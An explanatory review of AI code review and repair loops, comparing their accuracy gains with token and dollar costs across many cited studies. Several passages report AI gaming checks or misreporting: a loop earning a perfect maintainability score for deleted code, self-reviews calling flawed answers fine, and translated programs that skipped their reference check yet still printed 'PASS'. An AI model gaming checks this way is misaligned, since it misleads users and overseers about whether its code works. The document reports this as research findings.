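# Do review and refinement loops in AI-generated code pay for their cost?

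## What a review loop consists of and how its value is measured

In a review or refinement loop, an AI system checks and revises code written by a language model before anyone uses the code. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text and code, can write a whole program from a request in plain English, but its first draft is sometimes wrong. Many coding tools therefore run the draft and return the error messages to the model, pass the draft to a second model for criticism, or simply ask for something better, sometimes for many rounds. Every round costs money and keeps the user waiting. Whether the improvement in the code is worth that cost depends on how the loop gets its feedback and on what else the same money could have bought.

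*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model writes a database query to list the customers who have both an order "On Road" and an order "Shipped". The first draft selected everyone with an order in either state, which was too many people. The model then described the query in words, compared the description with the request, and labeled the query wrong. Its first revision replaced "or" with "and", but a single order has only one status, so the query returned an empty table. After another round of description and comparison, the model wrote two separate queries, one for each status, and kept the names that appeared in both results. It labeled this version correct, and the loop stopped.

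One of the two revisions fixed nothing, which is fairly common. The final verdict came only from the model itself. The last query matches customers by name, so it would produce a false match if two different people were called Savannah and one had an order on the road while the other had an order shipped.

### The parts of a loop

Any such loop has five parts:

- a writer, the model that turns the task into a draft;
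- a feedback source, which produces information about the current code;
- a reviser, which receives the task, the current code and the feedback and writes a new version (often the same model as the writer);
- a rule for keeping or discarding the revision;
- a stopping rule.

The writer turns a task x into a draft y₀. In round t, the feedback source produces fₜ from x and yₜ, and the reviser produces a candidate from x, yₜ and fₜ. The keeping rule then sets yₜ₊₁ to either the candidate or yₜ. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) studies something close to the simplest version of this loop. A script runs the code against tests. If a test fails, the model gets the problem, its last attempt and the error message, and tries again, up to four times.

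Published loops often lack a rule for keeping the better version. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that returns the last version by default, even if an earlier one was better. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies that also re-tests the techniques on a large scale, uses a stricter design. Its analyser loop accepts a revision only if the code still passes the visible tests and the analyser reports fewer problems.

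Stopping rules usually combine a success condition with a limit on rounds. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers tend to pick the limit by habit and seldom justify it with data. The success condition matters at least as much. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) removed the tests from their loop on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. Accuracy fell to 52%, below the 60% of the first drafts. Without tests to signal when to stop, the system kept editing code that already worked.

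### Three kinds of feedback

*A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) sorts feedback into compiler, execution, human and self-refinement feedback, and Kadam's list is longer. Most feedback in automated loops is one of three kinds.

Compiling or running the code produces execution feedback, such as error messages and failed tests. This feedback shows how the program behaves, but only on the inputs tested. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 revise its answers to MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the pass rate rose from 72.8% to at most 76.4% without execution feedback, and to 80.6% with test results.

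An analyser checks code against fixed rules for style, complexity or security without running it. This takes little compute and gives repeatable results, but a loop designed only to reduce the number of issues the analyser reports can satisfy the rules without serving their purpose. Kadam cites a case in which deleted code received a perfect maintainability score.

A model's opinion of the code can address anything, including whether the program does what the user meant, but it is also the kind of feedback most likely to contain nothing useful. Madaan and colleagues found that when ChatGPT reviewed its own answers to maths problems, its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

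Real systems mix the three. The reviewer agent in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) can read files, run commands and write its own tests before it gives a verdict. Calling a system "a reviewer" therefore doesn't specify what evidence its verdict is based on. A model that only reads the code is doing static review, and its results should not be pooled with those of a model that also runs the code.

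### Outcomes

"Better code" covers several properties, and a loop can improve one while worsening another. The least demanding is executability, which *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines as the share of generated programs that compile and run directly. A calculator program that opens but adds incorrectly still counts as executable.

The pass rate, a stricter measure, is the share of tasks whose final code passes every test used for scoring. These tests should stay hidden from the loop, because otherwise it keeps revising the code until it fits them. Chen and colleagues showed the model one of the three tests for each MBPP problem and held back the other two. Arimbur's experiment used the same tests to guide the repair and score the result, so its final pass rates are probably somewhat inflated.

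Tests that a model writes for itself bring a different problem, which is that they can pass incorrect programs. Shinn and colleagues used such tests on HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python functions. Only 1.4% of the programs that passed the loop's own tests were wrong, and the pass rate rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, 16.3% were wrong, and the pass rate fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. Hidden tests also miss errors. According to Kadam, HumanEval+, which has 80 times as many tests as the original, lowered measured pass rates by as much as 19 to 29%.

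Maintainability is how easily a programmer can read and change the code. Researchers measure it by counting rule violations, computing complexity scores from nesting and branching, or asking people or models for ratings. All of these are proxies, and their quality varies. In one comparison that Kadam cites, models' readability ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. Kadam's own model judge did much better, at 0.79 against Kadam's manual ratings.

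Evaluators measure security by counting an analyser's warnings or by attacking the program. The number of warnings depends heavily on the tool. On the same generated code, Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of programs and CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17%. The better benchmarks count a program only if it both works and resists attack, because a program that does nothing would otherwise count as secure. Speed is measured as running time relative to a reference solution. Small gains may be noise, because in one set of measurements clock times varied by 12% between identical runs, while counts of processor instructions varied by 0.03%.

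Code can pass its tests without being readable, efficient or secure. A functional test compares outputs with expected outputs for chosen inputs, and tidy and tangled code can produce the same output. Madaan and colleagues give the example of a function that sums the numbers from 1 to N by adding them one at a time. This function and the formula N(N+1)/2 both return the right answer, so both pass an ordinary test, but the formula needs only a handful of operations however large N is. Tests of normal behaviour also usually leave out the inputs that attacks rely on.

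The gap between passing tests and overall quality is large in current models too. In Kadam's re-test, single drafts by Claude Opus 5.5 passed 96.4% of HumanEval+. On BaxBench, where the task is to write the server side of a web application, only 58.5% were both correct and secure. An analyser found at least one maintainability issue in 87.0% of the same model's answers to a third set of Python tasks. The figures come from different tasks, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a pass rate is a poor summary of quality. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality other than correctness and the one their technique targeted.

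### Costs and the basic test

The resources a loop uses can be measured in model calls, tokens, dollars and the time the user waits. A call is one request to a model and its reply. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a fragment of a word. Providers bill by the token, so the dollar cost depends on the number of tokens and the model's price.

Token use and running time do not increase in proportion. ChatDev, a system in which several agents develop software by talking to each other, used 22,949 tokens per program, about three times as many as a single-agent tool, but took 148 seconds, more than nine times as long. It also wrote about twice as much code, so review does not explain all of the difference. The split of tokens between drafting and reviewing matters too.

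Review can cost little per task. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, one batch of 27 reviews cost $0.99, under four cents each. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had models review draft solutions to 116 medium and hard contest problems without running the code. One review pass added 12 to 25 cents and 29 to 74 seconds per task.

A review round is worth running if its expected gain in value exceeds its cost and no other use of the same money would gain more. Suppose a correct program is worth V dollars to its user, and a round costing c dollars raises the chance of correctness from p to q. The first condition is (q − p) × V > c. If the round also makes the code slower or less secure, that loss is subtracted from the left side, and the cost of waiting is added to the right.

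Xiang and colleagues report that drafts by Codex GPT-5.5 passed 71.6% of the time, and that a review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the rate to 89.7% for an extra 25 cents. That meets the first condition if a correct program is worth more than about $1.40, which is very little for working software. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed its own drafts, the pass rate stayed at 91.4% for an extra 16 cents, so the review was not worth its cost on correctness alone, whatever the value of V.

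For the second condition, *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) offers a measure. If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, the expected number of independent attempts before a success is 1/R, so a correct solution costs C/R on average. Applying this roughly to the averages above gives 49 cents per correct program for Codex with Claude's review and 25 cents for Claude alone, so the review is poor value for anyone who can have Claude write the program instead.

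The measure assumes that somebody can recognise a correct answer at no cost. It also assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the next one's chance of success, but a model fails some problems every time. Erol and colleagues include a hired human expert among the options, which sets a useful upper limit on V, because a repair is not worth more than a programmer would charge for it. They found that self-refinement rarely justified its cost, but they tested it on maths and knowledge questions, not on code.

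### Three baselines

The measured value of a loop depends on the baseline. Most studies compare the loop with a single draft from the same model. This comparison is necessary because a loop that cannot improve on its starting point is useless, but it favors the loop, which may use several times as much compute.

A review loop makes more model calls than a single draft, so a fairer comparison gives the model the same number of calls to write independent drafts. If the loop makes four calls, the model writes four drafts, and a test or ranking program keeps the best one. This is called best-of-n sampling. When it does as well as the loop, the loop's benefit came from the extra attempts rather than the feedback. The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Kadam re-ran 66 published techniques, including loops, on one model and found that 51 improved their target over a single draft, while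 one clearly beat best-of-n. Best-of-n does need a good way to choose among drafts, which is not always available.

The third baseline is a single draft from a more capable model, as in the comparison of Claude alone with reviewed Codex. It is the easiest of the three to run and probably matters most to a buyer, but prices and model rankings change so fast that any particular result is soon out of date.

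### Origins, and what has changed since 2023

Most designs still in use are based on four papers published between March and July 2023. In Self-Refine, one model wrote, criticised and revised its own output for at most four iterations. The paper's two code tasks were making programs faster and making them more readable. Reflexion added tests written by the model and a short memory of written reflections on past failures. Self-Debug, the source of the database example, had the model explain its code and stopped after a "correct" verdict or ten turns. ChatDev gave the roles of programmer, reviewer and tester to separate agents, and ended each subtask after two modifications that changed nothing or ten rounds of communication. ChatDev used GPT-3.5, and the other three papers used models up to GPT-4.

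First drafts have improved a great deal since, so a reviewer now has fewer wrong drafts to fix relative to the correct ones it might spoil. GPT-4 solved 72.8% of the 500 MBPP problems, which meant 364 correct drafts and 136 wrong ones. A reviewer that spoiled one correct draft in ten would have lost about 36 programs, but could have gained up to 136 by repairing the wrong ones. On the 116 contest problems of Xiang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 106 correct drafts and ten wrong ones. At the same rate of damage, a reviewer would lose about 11 programs there and could gain at most ten.

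How much a first draft leaves to fix depends on the task. Claude Opus 5.5 scores close to the maximum on HumanEval+, a set that has probably leaked into training data. In Kadam's tests, its single drafts passed 69.8% of the time on contest problems set after its training ended. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long tasks in real code repositories, they passed 75.2% of the time.

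## Where the tokens go in a loop

A language model keeps nothing in memory between calls, so a tool has to send the task, the current code and the feedback again each time it asks for a revision. Many tools also send the whole conversation so far. The provider charges for all of this text as input, even when the revision changes only one line.

### The cost of rereading

Suppose the task description has P tokens, the code S tokens and each review r tokens. In each round, one call reads the code, then writes a review and a complete revised version of about the same length. If every round starts fresh, with only the task and the latest code, the input over k rounds is

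k(P + S).

If the tool keeps the history, each finished round adds its review and its new version of the code, S + r tokens, to the input of every later round. Round t then reads P + S + (t − 1)(S + r) tokens, and the total over k rounds is

k(P + S) + (S + r) × k(k − 1)/2.

With a 1,000-token task, a 4,000-token program and 500-token reviews, the model reads 25,000 tokens over five rounds if each round starts fresh, and 70,000 if the tool keeps the history. The first round reads 5,000 tokens either way, but with the history the fifth reads 23,000. Over ten rounds the totals are 50,000 and 252,500 tokens, because the total with history grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. The output is 4,500 tokens per round either way.

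Starting fresh uses fewer tokens, but the model then has no record of which fixes have failed and may try one again. Reflexion compromises by keeping short written reflections, which preserve the lesson of a failed attempt without most of its text.

Coding agents usually keep the conversation history. OpenHands, an agent studied in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), resends all of it with every call. Agents also make more calls than the example suggests, because they make a new one after each file they open and each test they run. The total is the number of calls multiplied by the average context resent with each call (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, *FlowPlan*, 2026). The baseline in *FlowPlan* was Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It used an average of 3.7 million tokens per issue on SWE-bench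 Pro, a set of real issues from software repositories.

### What prompt caching changes

Few users pay full price for all that rereading. With prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the price of cached input at roughly one-tenth of the standard price. The discount can be larger. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation lists prices per million tokens of $4 for ordinary input, $5 for input written to the cache, $0.20 for input read from it, and $20 for output.

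At those prices, the 70,000 input tokens of the five-round example cost 28 cents without caching. With caching, 23,000 of them are new and go into the cache, and the other 47,000 are read from it at a lower price, so the input costs about 12 cents. The fresh design's input costs 10 cents, so keeping the history adds only about two cents, although the model reads almost three times as many tokens. Output costs 45 cents in all three cases. In a short loop with working caching, the length of the model's output therefore affects the bill more than whether the tool keeps the history.

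Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Break the Cache* that caching cut the cost of long agent sessions by 41% to 80%, depending on which of four models they used. Their agents did web research, not coding, and most of the saving came from caching the 10,000 tokens of instructions that began every prompt. A loop with short instructions and a lot of new code in each round would probably save less.

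A loop can also lose its cache without anyone noticing. Changing a tool definition invalidates the whole cache, because tool definitions come first in the prompt. By default, a cache entry expires five minutes after the start of the last request that used it, so if a test suite runs for six minutes between two rounds, the input for the next round costs full price. Developers can extend the lifetime to one hour by paying twice the ordinary input price for the cache write. Because prompts must begin identically to share a cache, a reviewer agent with its own instructions and tools can't reuse the writer's cached conversation, even when it reads the same code.

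Caching lowers the bill but does not reduce the number of tokens in each call. Sepidband and colleagues found that cache reads made up 96% to 98% of the tokens their baseline agent used. The cached history still takes up space in the context window, the most text a model can handle at once.

Researchers disagree about whether those cheap reads are still the largest part of the bill. Bai and colleagues found that cache reads accounted for the most tokens and the most dollars in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's work. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports 2,700 runs of another model, Kimi K3, in which output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. The difference probably comes from prices and from how much each agent reads and writes. On Anthropic's price list, an output token costs as much as reading 50 cached tokens with Claude Sonnet 4 and 100 with the newer Opus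 5.5. If other providers' prices change in the same way, writing fewer tokens will matter more relative to trimming the history.

### How much goes to review

The formula gives the cost of a round, but not the share of a whole job that goes to checking and revising. In *Tokenomics*, Salim, Latendresse and colleagues (2026) measured that share in the multi-agent system ChatDev, running on GPT-5. They gave it 30 small programming jobs, from a Fibonacci generator to a chess game, logged every call and assigned each to a stage of development.

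| Stage | Runs with this stage | Average share of tokens in those runs | Share averaged over all 30 runs | Input as a share of the stage's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 30 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| First coding | 30 | 8.6% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Code completion | 6 | 26.8% | 5.4% | 47.7% |
| Code review | 30 | 59.4% | 59.4% | 51.4% |
| Testing | 12 | 10.3% | 4.1% | 60.8% |
| Documentation | 30 | 20.1% | 20.1% | 80.2% |

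The published averages in the third column add up to about 128% because each one covers only the runs in which the stage occurred. ChatDev's agents skipped testing in 18 of the 30 runs and skipped code completion, which fills in unfinished files, in 24. The fourth column counts skipped stages as zero, so it adds up to 100%. Code review accounts for 59.4% of the tokens in both columns, about seven times the share of first coding.

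Over a whole job, 53.9% of the tokens were input, 24.4% were output and 21.6% were reasoning, the text that a model writes for itself before it answers. Almost all of the tokens in first coding went to writing, while about half of those in review went to rereading. Output costs more than input ($10 versus $1.25 per million tokens for GPT-5, according to Bai and colleagues), so the gap between the two stages is smaller in dollars than in tokens. By a rough calculation from the averages, review accounts for about 62% of the bill and first coding for about 15%, assuming that reasoning is billed as output and there is no caching.

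These results come from one framework and one model, and ChatDev's agents pass the full code back and forth, which a leaner design could avoid. More importantly, Salim and colleagues did not measure the benefit of review, since they neither scored the finished programs nor ran the same jobs without the review stage. Their figures show that review used a lot of tokens in this system, but not that those tokens were wasted.

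A newer agent also uses many tokens after its first attempt. In baseline runs by Sepidband and colleagues, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 used roughly two-thirds of its tokens after the first substantial edit, both on SWE-bench Pro and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked issues. The agent made about 31 more calls after that edit to reread files, inspect its changes and run tests. Those calls use especially many tokens because each one resends a conversation that is already long. On a third benchmark, of security bugs in C and C++ programs, sessions lasted only about 15 calls, and the agent used fairly equal shares of its tokens before and after the first edit.

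FlowPlan is meant to shorten that tail. It gives the agent a graph of the function it is repairing, which shows either the possible execution paths or how values move through the code. The agent states how it intends to change the graph and edits the code. It then uses a tool to check whether the new graph matches the plan, and can stop if it does.

With Haiku 4.5, this cut token use by 53% to 54% on SWE-bench Pro and by 65% to 68% on SWE-bench Verified. About three-quarters of the saving came after the first edit. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, which used far fewer tokens to begin with, it cut token use by 24% to 28% across the two benchmarks. The share of issues solved did not change significantly in any setting. But it moved by up to 4.6 percentage points in either direction, and the researchers ran each of the 158 to 218 issues per benchmark only once, so a small drop is still possible.

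In the same experiments, forbidding the agent to run any code reduced token use by 19% to 44%, again with no significant change in the share of issues solved. AgentDiet, which uses a second model to compress the history, did much worse, with results ranging from a 21% saving to a 13% increase, because the compression needs extra calls and the rewritten history has to be cached again. These results suggest that much late checking adds little on these benchmarks, and that skipping unnecessary calls saves more reliably than making each call smaller.

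### Expensive runs are not more successful

If extra rounds usually helped, the runs that used the most tokens should solve more problems. Bai and colleagues tested this by running OpenHands with eight models on all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, four times each. (One author works for All Hands AI, which develops OpenHands.) For the same issue and model, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average. In the most extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

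The researchers ranked the four runs of each issue by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, accuracy fell back in the runs that used the most. The costly runs also contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file, which looks more like unproductive repetition than careful work.

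Comparing runs of the same issue answers the most obvious objection, that hard problems use many tokens and are rarely solved. But it doesn't show that stopping high-token runs early would do no harm. A run may use many tokens because it made a mistake early, and the later rounds may be its only chance to recover. The result is good evidence against treating a high token count as a sign of thoroughness, but weaker evidence about when to stop a run.

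Agents also use more tokens when they are failing. All eight models failed on 100 of the issues and all eight solved another 230. Every model used more tokens on the issues they all failed than on those they all solved, but the difference varied from under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models have no reliable way to recognise an issue they can't solve, so they keep exploring and retrying.

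A loop is hard to budget for because its token use is hard to predict. When the models were asked to estimate their own token use in advance, their estimates were consistently too low and correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best. Human ratings of difficulty did not help much either. Of the issues that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour.

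Smékal found that a single trial run costing 11 cents reduced the typical error in predicting a new task's cost under other task descriptions and reasoning settings from 161% to 36%. Cutting a full specification down to a short user story raised spending by 29.7% on average, and by 115% on one task, with no measurable change in the share of runs that succeeded. The experiment covered only five tasks, so the averages are rough.

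### What makes a review cheaper or more expensive

The size of a change is the most obvious influence on the cost of reviewing it. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the quality of the surrounding code also matters. The team registered their main hypothesis and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards. They sampled 465 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) from 246 repositories, all written by AI agents. Four reviewer agents examined each change for security, performance, design and logic, and a fifth applied fixes. The team ran this process with three models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.

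CodeHealth is a score from 1 to 10 that an analyser calculates from problems such as long methods, deep nesting and duplicated logic. Changes of the same size used 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens for each additional point, depending on the model. The review stage used about 85% of the tokens and accounted for most of the difference. Reviewers took more turns on unhealthy code and read more of it, but they did not write more comments. Tokens per comment therefore fell by 5.0% to 7.6% for each additional point, and were 30% to 42% lower for a typical healthy change, with a score of 9.7, than for a typical unhealthy one, with a score of 2.8.

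File length seems to explain much of this. The median file had 2,146 lines in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy group. Once the researchers adjusted for file size, the link between CodeHealth and cost disappeared for all three models. They argue that poor design raises costs partly by making files longer. This is plausible, since the reading tool returned at most 500 lines per call and a long file can take several calls. But the researchers can't tell from the data whether files are long because of poor design or for other reasons. A team that wants cheaper reviews has better grounds for splitting up large files than for raising the CodeHealth score in other ways.

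The size of the change affected token use more than the score did. By the study's estimates, doubling the number of changed lines raised it by 25% to 51%.

The researchers counted comments but did not check whether the comments were correct, so a "finding" here may be a false alarm. They also have a commercial interest, because Markus Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth tool and benefits from a result that links the score to lower AI bills. The team registered the study in advance, which reduces that concern, and published the adjustment for file size even though it weakens the case for the score.

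A badly designed tool can quickly raise token use, as an accident during the study showed. Some repositories contained generated files with a single line millions of characters long, and the reading and search tools initially had no limit on line length. One search or file read could therefore add millions of characters to the conversation. One reviewer finished normally after taking in 1.8 million input tokens, hundreds of times the usual amount for a similar change. The team then capped line length and collected the data for 67 pull requests again.

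In *OpenCodeReview*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) base their design on such limits. Fixed rules, not the model, determine which files to review and what to check in each. A separate agent then reviews each file, using a small set of tools that return at most 500 lines or 100 search results. Finally, a filter checks the comments against the changed lines alone and deletes any that those lines contradict. The researchers compared this system with the review commands of Claude Code and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 200 real pull requests for which experts had confirmed 1,505 comments. In the table, precision is the share of a system's comments that matched a confirmed comment, and recall is the share of confirmed comments that the system found.

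| Model | Review tool | Tokens per pull request | Precision | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenCodeReview | 385,000 | 33.9% | 20.0% | 1 min 23 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 5,664,000 | 7.2% | 28.9% | 13 min 6 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenCodeReview | 352,000 | 37.8% | 11.7% | 1 min 6 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 2,062,000 | 15.9% | 12.7% | 5 min 38 s |
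| GPT-5.5 | OpenCodeReview | 422,000 | 32.1% | 15.5% | 2 min 51 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 525,000 | 27.8% | 4.9% | 2 min 58 s |

Across the five models tested in both OpenCodeReview and Claude Code, OpenCodeReview's narrower design used roughly 5 to 15 times fewer tokens and was much more precise, but it found fewer of the experts' issues with every model. With Opus 4.6, Claude Code matched 134 more expert comments, using about 7.9 million extra tokens for each. It also produced almost 5,000 more comments that matched nothing, which somebody would have to read. For routine changes, the additional matches are not worth the extra tokens and reading, but they could be where a missed bug would be very expensive.

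Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, and the team built the system it was testing, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The scoring also used a language model to decide whether two comments made the same point, and an unmatched comment may still be correct if the experts missed the problem. Neither issue is likely to explain a tenfold difference in tokens. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) also provides some support for simpler designs. It reports that a single-agent reviewer did as well as or better than a multi-agent one while using significantly fewer tokens.

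## Repair driven by test failures and error messages

Running a program uses no tokens, and a failed run usually produces a short error message, so execution provides feedback for few tokens. The simplest loop that uses this feedback sends the model the task, the last program and the error message, and repeats until every test passes or the loop reaches its limit on rounds.

Arimbur ran this loop with seven models on 164 HumanEval problems and 257 MBPP problems, allowing up to four repairs each. The table shows the pass rates.

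| Model | HumanEval, first draft | After 2 repairs | After 4 repairs | MBPP, first draft | After 2 repairs | After 4 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 75.6% | 76.8% | 55.6% | 69.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 67.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 87.2% | 89.6% | 65.4% | 80.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 92.7% | 93.9% | 72.0% | 88.7% | 92.6% |
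| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 70.8% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 63.8% | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 86.6% | 90.2% | 66.5% | 89.1% | 92.2% |

Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. The first two rounds of repair produced 76% to 95% of the gain. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on HumanEval, the first round fixed 15 of 22 wrong drafts and the next three fixed one more. The smallest model also improved, although Olausson and colleagues had found that weaker models from 2022 and 2023 often failed to improve or got worse.

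Some of the gain had little to do with debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval, but it started 13 points below the cheaper Flash, partly because its reasoning text sometimes caused errors in the script that extracts the code from each reply. A better script would have recovered the code from those drafts without another call to the model. On an extra set of 50 contest problems, Flash went from 0% to 16%, and Arimbur attributes the initial zero partly to the input and output format the problems required.

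### Repair rates by type of error

The models repaired some types of error more often than others. On HumanEval, they eventually fixed about 77% of name errors, in which the code uses a variable or function that doesn't exist, and about 66% of syntax errors. They fixed only about 45% of assertion errors, in which the program runs but returns a wrong answer, probably because a name error identifies what is missing, while a failed assertion shows only that the logic is wrong somewhere. On MBPP, where the problems are shorter, the models fixed about 63% of assertion errors.

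Unfortunately, wrong answers were also the most common failure for all seven models. Better models made fewer mistakes, but in much the same proportions. Some failed repairs returned to an earlier type of error. On one problem, Llama 4 Maverick's code went from a wrong answer to a name error, then to two more wrong answers, and finally ran out of time.

The wording of the repair request also seems to matter. When Arimbur asked Llama 3.3 70B to reason about the cause of the error before fixing it, two repairs added 12.2 points instead of 6.7. The size of this effect is uncertain because the model's first drafts scored from 81.1% to 84.1% in runs that should have been identical.

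### Repair compared with fresh drafts

A model call used for repair could instead generate a fresh attempt. For four of the models, Arimbur compared the repair loop with five independent drafts per problem, counting a problem as solved if any of the five passed. Repair did better with Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%), while fresh drafts did better with Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% against 76.8%). Each of these differences amounts to four to six problems. For Qwen3 32B, the two methods tied. The fresh drafts also used a higher temperature, which makes the output more random, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the error message.

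Arimbur also reports that repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, but the comparison favors repair. Repair stopped at the first program that passed, while the other method generated all five drafts even if the first was correct. Anyone who has the tests can stop early with fresh drafts too. By a rough calculation from the published totals, doing so with Llama 3.3 70B would take 70,000 to 80,000 tokens, compared with 112,000 for repair and 231,000 for all five drafts. This assumes that drafts for hard problems are no longer than the rest. The experiment therefore slightly supports repair on accuracy for the more capable models, but it doesn't show that repair saves tokens.

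### When the same tests guide the repair and give the score

Arimbur's loop used the same tests for feedback and scoring, so a wrong program that happened to pass ended the loop and counted as a success. Each extra round gave this another chance to happen. The setup also assumes that a complete set of tests exists before the code does, but someone asking for a new program rarely has one.

*SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Ezra Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) also compares a system that can retry with a model that had one attempt. The system plans and makes changes to existing code, runs the tests, and makes up to three attempts to repair any failures. With GPT-4.1, it solved 51.2% of 445 editing tasks on the first try and 68.6% after repair. Claude Sonnet 4, the best single model on the benchmark's leaderboard, solved 64.8% with one attempt and no test results. A fairer baseline is a single agent with GPT-4.1,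 the same tests and the same limit on rounds, which solved 60.0%.

Repair still helps when code is scored on hidden tests. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave several repair methods up to five attempts and scored the results on tests that the loops never saw. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, a Self-Debug loop raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 63.1% to 72.8% and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 72.5% to 80.5%. On HumanEval, where Claude Sonnet 4 already solved 97.2%, the same loop added 1.3 points. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how many first drafts are wrong.

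### How many repairs are useful

Kiecker and colleagues tested whether the usual limit of three repairs is enough by allowing ten. They ran four published tools and a basic chat loop with three cheap models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-4o mini). They ran one of the tools, OpenCodeInterpreter, both with and without the tests in its first prompt. The table shows how much each repair raised the number of completed tasks relative to the step before, averaged over the models. The last column combines the published averages for repairs four to ten, so it is approximate.

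| Tool | Task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repairs 4–10 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic chat loop | Writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 26% |
| CASCADE | Writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 1% |
| LDB | Translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1% |
| INTERVENOR | Writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 4% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in first prompt | Writing code | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
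| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | Writing code | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 2.5% |

Three repairs were enough for most of the tools, but the basic loop was still improving noticeably at the fourth and fifth. Each tool's curve had a similar shape with all three models, so Kiecker and colleagues argue that the design of the loop and its feedback matters more than the choice of model. They ran most configurations only once, so the small differences in later rounds may be noise. They also warn that stronger models may need fewer repairs.

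In the version of OpenCodeInterpreter that left the tests out of the first prompt, the tool completed almost ten times as many tasks after one repair, while in the version that included them, the first repair added under 5%. Most of the early failures without tests were therefore probably due to missing information, such as the exact function name or output format that the tests required. Arimbur's models also wrote their MBPP drafts without seeing the tests, which may explain part of their large gains on that benchmark. A developer who already has tests should put them in the first prompt, because that costs less than generating a failed draft to find out what they require.

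Repairs stayed useful for longer in a harder setting. In *More with Less* (Shen, Xu and Zhang, 2026), three open models translated 30 scientific programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, which are different ways of writing parallel code for graphics chips or multi-core processors. The system allowed nine repairs. In the hardest direction, OpenMP to SYCL, at most 12.5% of first drafts passed, and repair raised the rate to 58.3%, 75.0% or 79.2%, depending on the model. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, repair also raised the pass rate from 56.7% to 93.3% for CUDA to OpenMP, and from 33.3% to 95.8% for OpenMP to CUDA.

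The two studies disagree less than it appears from these numbers, since most of the gains in translation also came within five rounds. Very weak first drafts explain part of the difference, because they leave a lot to fix. They can't explain all of it, because in the experiments of Kiecker and colleagues, Qwen3.5 also completed only about 30% of translations at first, yet its gains levelled off after very few repairs.

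The kinds of faults probably matter as well. SYCL is less common in training data, and a draft can contain several unrelated mistakes. Runtime faults can appear only after the code compiles, so one program may need several different repairs in sequence. Compiler messages are also specific, and Shen and colleagues' system uses a separate repair prompt for each type of failure.

The compiler strictly checks syntax and types, but the loop's test of correctness was weak because it accepted any program that exited normally without printing a failure message. Shen and colleagues later had a language model examine 999 translations from their system and an older one, and the model rejected 117 that the loop had accepted. Of these, 31 contained placeholder code, 28 gave wrong numbers, and 25 skipped the check against a reference answer. One program printed "PASS" even though the translation had removed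 that check.

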